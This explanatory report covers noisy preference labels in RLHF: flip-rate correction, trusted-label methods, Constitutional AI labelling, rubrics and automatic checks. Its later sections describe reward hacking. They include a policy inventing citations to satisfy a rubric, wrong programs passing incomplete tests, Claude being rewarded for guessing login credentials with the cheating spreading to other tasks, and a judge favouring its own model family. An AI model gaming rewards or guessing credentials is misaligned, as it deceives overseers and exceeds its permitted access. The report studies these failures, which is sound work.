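As before, p is the probability that the policy's implied scores give to the recorded choice. The method alternates between improving its estimates of ε and training the policy. When the estimated rate is 0.5, the label has no effect on training, and above 0.5 the method trains the policy towards the opposite choice.

These are the results with 40% of the labels flipped. Each cell shows accuracy on unaltered test comparisons, then the win rate against the starting policy, as judged by an AI.

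| Data and model | DPO | Corrected loss with one flip rate | Separate flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH_Golden, Pythia-1B | 58.6%, 26.9% | 56.8%, 54.1% | 98.8%, 78.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 51.9%, 64.4% | 47.7%, 57.8% | 70.8%, 69.8% |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0%, 56.1% | 64.0%, 55.9% | 78.9%, 68.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 62.1%, 35.4% | 63.1%, 36.7% | 78.5%, 59.0% |

The gains are large, but the test suited the method, which looked for the same type of formula that the researchers had used to choose which labels to flip. They did make its task harder by giving it only the lengths. Human mistakes may not follow such a formula. Without added flips, the method raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the model's win rate stayed at about 67%.

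### With a few trusted labels

It is generally impossible to tell from labels alone how often they are wrong. If 74% of labels favour response A over response B, the true preference for A could be 90% with a flip rate of 0.2, or 74% with no flips. A small set of trusted labels can resolve this ambiguity. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set to estimate two error rates for each response, where μ is the chance that it is labelled bad if it is good, and ν is the chance that it is labelled good if it is bad. The method works with labels that rate a single response as good or bad, not with comparisons.

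A network guesses both rates, and the method uses them to work out what the noisy labels would have been without errors. It then compares these repaired labels with the trusted ones through optimal transport, which measures the least total change needed to turn one collection of examples into another. Matching two examples costs little if their texts and labels are similar. Training adjusts the guessed rates to reduce the total cost, so that repaired labels come to resemble trusted labels on similar text. Finally, the reward model trains on a version of the corrected loss with two rates. For a response labelled good, it is

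[(1 − ν) × L(good) − μ × L(bad)] / (1 − μ − ν)

If both rates equal ε, this is the formula from Chowdhury and colleagues.

Pan and colleagues kept 5% of each dataset as trusted labels and added artificial errors to the rest. The table shows R², the share of variation in the true labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | No correction | Best method without trusted labels | Best earlier method with them | CleanRM |
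|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Separate error rates mattered most. With a single rate for all responses, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.34 to 0.10. Better rewards also led to safer policies. When Pan and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B on the corrected reward from PKU-SafeRLHF, the model scored 0.79 on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, compared with 0.67 without correction.

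All the noise in these tests was synthetic, and the "trusted" labels were the datasets' original ones, which may contain mistakes. A real project has to pay for more reliable labels. If 5% of the labels had to be trusted ones, a dataset the size of Anthropic's would need about 8,000. Pan and colleagues suggest getting them from experts or from repeated labelling. Experts are expensive, and repeated labelling by the same kind of people will copy any mistake they share into the trusted set.

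### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose no labeller knows Michael Collins stayed in orbit, and they all choose the livelier but inaccurate moon-landing story. The majority vote is then unanimous, and labellers give the same answer each time an item is repeated. Expectation-maximisation rates them all as highly reliable. If someone who knows the history joins the team and picks the accurate answer, the newcomer gets the lowest reliability score.

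More data would not help, because two opposite situations can produce the same share of labels. If 90% of people truly prefer A and 20% of labels flip, 74% of labels favour A. If only 10% prefer A and 80% of labels flip, 74% still do. Chowdhury and colleagues rule out the second case by assuming a flip rate below 0.5, and Cao and colleagues start every labeller's reliability at 0.5 or higher. Both assumptions are sensible for people in general, but the labels can't confirm them, and they can be false for a particular kind of question.

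*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues more generally that even complete knowledge of what a person would choose in every situation would not reveal what they want. It explains behaviour by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, someone who chooses a fluent but false answer may want accuracy and have been fooled, or may simply like fluent writing.

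Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, can't resolve this ambiguity. A sensible account might say that a person pursues certain goals fairly well. An account in which the person has the opposite goals and consistently acts against them predicts the same behaviour and is almost as simple. Other absurd accounts are even simpler, such as one in which the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. They conclude that separating preferences from mistakes requires normative assumptions, which are judgements about what counts as a mistake and can't come from observation. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

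One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and one can invent absurd pairs of these that fit every observation. If simplicity can still pick out the right laws, it may also pick out the right preferences. Defenders of the argument answer that the two cases may differ, because people may not have a single reward function in their heads. The simplest model of a labeller might then predict every choice without containing anything that corresponds to a preference or a mistake.

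Identifying wrong preference labels takes a standard from outside the data, such as a fact, an expert's judgement or a decision about how a model should behave. Predicting the labels well does not show which ones are wrong. Movva and colleagues relied on a decision about model behaviour when they reversed Chatbot Arena votes for unsafe answers. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for sycophancy that needs a program able to recognise false beliefs.

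A developer can also give labellers the correct facts and ask them to choose again. After learning that Collins never walked on the moon, those who wanted an accurate answer would probably switch to A, while those who cared only about a child's enjoyment might not. This method treats an informed choice as better evidence of what people want than an uninformed one, a normative assumption that few would dispute. It works only for errors that someone has already noticed.

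## Do AI labels and automatic checks avoid these errors?

AI labels and automatic checks avoid some of these errors, such as misclicks and mistakes caused by fatigue. But an AI judge can miss the same falsehoods that people miss, and it repeats its own mistakes throughout a dataset. An automatic check is reliable only for the property it tests.

### How much reward data still comes from people

Nobody outside the leading companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models, which Lambert describes as unknown in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

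Some developers confirm that people still supply part of their preference data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google (2026) lists "human-preference data" among the training data for its Gemini 3 Pro family, and does the same for Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download. Neither company reports how much of this data people supply, either as a number or as a share.

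OpenAI discloses less on this point. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data from vendors and experienced professionals, conversations with users, and synthetic data from OpenAI's own models, but not preference labels. The summary follows a form that the EU's AI Act requires. The form has a field for the amount of training text (more than 10 trillion tokens here) but none for the number of human judgements.

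Other developers have published no such summary. When enforcement of the requirement began in August 2026, the research group AIAL found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). AIAL gave most of the summaries it graded a C for transparency. OpenAI's and Anthropic's first filings under a similar California law also omit details of individual datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

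As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

### What later human datasets recorded

Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 stages for Llama 2, its 2023 model. Labellers chose one of two responses and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. In the safety data they also recorded whether each response was safe, so a developer could tell whether the chosen response was safe or only the less harmful of two unsafe ones. Anthropic's 2022 comparisons did not include this label. For Llama 3, Meta also had labellers edit some of the chosen responses, which gave it three responses ranked from best to worst: edited, chosen and rejected.

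Meta kept its comparisons private. According to Lambert, the largest recent public human-labelled datasets are NVIDIA's. HelpSteer2 began with ratings of single responses, and NVIDIA later added comparisons in which labellers recorded how strongly they preferred one response and wrote down their reasons. HelpSteer3-Preference has more than 40,000 comparisons and covers more subjects, including programming and languages other than English.

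Developers have used the strength of a preference in several ways. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three, with these typical settings:

| Labeller's verdict | Margin (Llama 2) | Weight (HelpSteer2) | Assumed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 85% |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Negligibly better | 0 | – | 65% |

The margin method subtracts the margin from the score gap before calculating the loss, so the winner has to score well above the other response before the loss becomes small. The weight method multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight. The last method trains the reward model to predict the assumed probability instead of a certain win.

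These choices change the reward considerably. Suppose that 75% of labels favour response A, the rest favour B, and every labeller marks "significantly better". Ordinary training and the weight method both fit a score gap of 1.10. Assumed probabilities reduce the gap to 0.97, while the margin increases it to about 3.7, which would normally mean that 98% of labellers prefer A.

Weights matter when labellers disagree about a pair, because one "significantly better" for B cancels three "slightly better" verdicts for A. Weighting captures some of the strength of preference that a plain choice leaves out, but it also lets a labeller who exaggerates triple their influence. Afsharrad and colleagues argue that all these settings are arbitrary and propose learning the boundaries between verdicts from the data. Their reward models predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85%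 of the time.

### Labels from a model that follows written principles

Anthropic tested AI labels on a large scale soon after its first human-labelled project. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, but a language model produced all 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, so people supplied about 43% of the labels. The model followed a "constitution" of 16 short principles that the researchers wrote.

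Training began with imitation. A model tuned only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its own answer according to one of the principles and rewrote it, and it repeated this process several times. A pretrained model learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The next stage produced the labels:

1. The newly trained model wrote two responses to a harmful prompt.
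2. A second language model read both, along with a principle chosen at random. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The probabilities that this second model gave to the two options became the label.
4. The researchers combined these labels with the human ones, trained a reward model on them and used it for reinforcement learning, as in their earlier project.

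A probability from an AI judge contains more information than a single human choice. If the judge gives response A a 75% chance of being better than response B, training on that label fits a gap of 1.10 between their scores, while a single human choice of A sets no limit on the gap. Keeping the probabilities worked much better than rounding them to a choice of A or B.

The judge's probabilities were less useful when it reasoned step by step first, because it usually settled on one answer and gave a probability close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore limited these labels to between 40% and 60%, which corresponds to a reward gap of at most 0.41. Without this limit, the tuned models gave more extreme responses.

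### How the AI labels compared with human ones

At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers judged models trained with AI harmlessness labels to be less harmful than earlier models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The models with AI labels also almost never evaded a sensitive question, whereas the earlier models often did.

The result does not show that the AI system was a better judge than people given the same task. The human harmlessness labels came from the earlier project, whose instructions probably rewarded evasive replies. For the new evaluation, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions. The models trained with AI labels also began reinforcement learning after training on the rewritten answers, while the others started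 from a pretrained model. A fairer test would give human labellers the same principles and response pairs, then train both models from the same starting point.

Bai and colleagues also directly tested how well models pick the better of two responses, using 438 pairs that Anthropic's researchers had written and ranked. Large language models that reasoned step by step were almost as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Because the researchers decided the right answers, the test measures how well each method reproduced their standard.

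### Which errors the written principles change

AI labelling removes misclicks and spares people from reading distressing material. It also makes instructions easier to change, because a developer can rewrite a principle and relabel the whole dataset.

The principles are also easier to inspect than the labels they replace. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can read tens of thousands of choices and work out their combined effect. But a short list leaves most of the interpretation to the model. For example, an instruction to choose the less harmful response doesn't specify what counts as harm, or whose interests matter more when they conflict. The researchers chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should revise them.

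Systematic errors can get worse, because one model labels everything. If it lacks the fact that Michael Collins stayed in orbit, it may choose the false account of the moon landing every time. Adding other models would help only if they did not make the same mistake.

AI labels can also lead to over-optimisation. After too much training, Anthropic's models became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and so did using all 16 of them instead of one.

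A judge may also favour text from its own family of models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. This bias should mostly cancel out when both responses come from Claude, but it could distort comparisons between models from different developers or scores for single responses.

Anthropic still appears to use written principles to produce preference data. Toloka, a data-labelling company, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution it published in January 2026 to help generate preference rankings and synthetic conversations.

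### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric lists the criteria for a good response, so the judge doesn't have to work them out from a general principle. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a language model judges a response on each criterion, and a formula combines the results into a single reward. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks that have no single correct answer.

For the moon-landing prompt, a rubric might award three points for accuracy, two for language a six-year-old can follow, one for brevity and one for liveliness. The plain, accurate response gets 6 points, and the lively response that wrongly says Collins landed on the moon gets 4. The scores for each criterion show why the first response won, which a single choice between the two would not. A developer who thinks liveliness deserves more weight can raise the points for it.

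The rubric doesn't help if the judge can't recognise the error. A judge that accepts the story about Collins gives the false response all 7 points. Even a judge that often detects errors can rank the responses wrongly. Suppose it passes accurate responses on accuracy 90% of the time and inaccurate ones 60% of the time, and makes no mistakes on the other criteria. The accurate response then averages 5.7 points and the inaccurate one 5.8, because liveliness is easier to judge than accuracy.

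If each verdict instead had a 10% chance of being reversed, the accurate response would still lead, by 1.6 points rather than 2. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards, which is plausible for random errors like these. It also notes that rubrics make training depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

Rubrics add errors of their own. If a rubric omits a quality, responses get no credit for it, and the policy may lose that quality in training as it gains points elsewhere. A policy can also meet the wording of a criterion but not its purpose, which developers call reward hacking. For example, it may invent a source when the rubric rewards citations. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a way to reduce reward hacking and cites two other 2026 papers on the problem. Having models write the rubrics saves labour, but *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) notes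 that these rubrics still fall short of those written by people.

### Automatic checks

Some tasks need no judge, because a program can compare the answer to a sum with the known solution or run software against tests. The result can be used directly as a reward or to produce comparisons for a reward model, with correct answers preferred to incorrect ones.

Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can ask a model for the poem with and without that condition, then label the first response as preferred and the second as rejected. A program can check the opening letters, but this check doesn't measure the poem's quality, so it would also accept the word "Goldfish" repeated ten times.

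For the property it tests, a check like this removes differences of taste, trust in a confident tone and the preference for long answers. It does not determine what else should be rewarded. A solution with the right final number may contain faulty reasoning, and a correct program may be impossible for anyone else to maintain.

Incomplete tests cause a more serious problem. Suppose a policy writes a correct program 10% of the time, and 5% of its wrong programs pass the tests anyway. Every program that passes gets the same reward, so strong optimisation removes the failures and keeps the remaining programs in their original proportions. Under the formula for the best policy, the results are as follows:

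| Correct before training | Wrong but passing before | Correct after training | Wrong but passing after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 95% | 5% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 69% | 31% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 17% | 83% |

Training makes the policy more accurate in every row, but on the hardest tasks most of its final output is wrong in ways the tests can't detect. With better tests that passed only 1% of wrong programs, undetected errors in the middle row would end at about 8% instead of 31%. Actual training could do better or worse than the formula, depending on whether correct programs or loopholes are easier for the policy to find.

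Proof checkers such as Lean are much stricter. They accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so an invalid proof should not pass unless the checker has a bug. But someone first has to translate the problem into a formal language. If the translation leaves out a condition, the policy can earn the reward by proving a different and perhaps trivial statement.

Faulty rewards also occur in current commercial training. Anthropic found that some tasks in which Claude operated a computer had accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials. The fault lay in what the tasks rewarded, not in a labeller's mistake. Related cheating then appeared in tasks outside the training set. Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks and removed the faulty ones from later training runs.

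Claude also mentioned grading more often in coding tasks than in tasks meant to teach good behaviour. Reward-seeking requires noticing a grader, but a model can notice one without seeking reward.

### What people are still needed for

The case against human labels is strongest where people are expensive and unreliable judges. If a test can establish that a program works, it makes little sense to pay someone to guess from its appearance. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. A typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and developers expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems. The responses being compared should also come from the model in training or a closely related one, so the comparisons lose value as the model changes. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data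 that never contributes to a finished model.

Automatic checks can't determine matters of taste or values, such as whether a joke is funny or a condolence letter is kind. An AI judge can give an answer, but it is only a prediction of what people would think. A judge that always picks the more popular response also hides disagreement, as a majority vote does, unless the developer keeps the judge's probabilities and checks them against people's choices.

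Human judgements also provide an outside standard for checking AI judges. If a model trains on its own labels, its agreement with them is little evidence that they are right. Checking takes far fewer labels than training. With 400 independent comparisons, a developer can estimate how often an AI judge agrees with people to within about five percentage points, whereas Anthropic's experiment used more than 180,000 AI labels for training. The checkers need enough time and knowledge to judge well, because a quick majority vote could confirm mistakes that the AI judge has learned from human writing.
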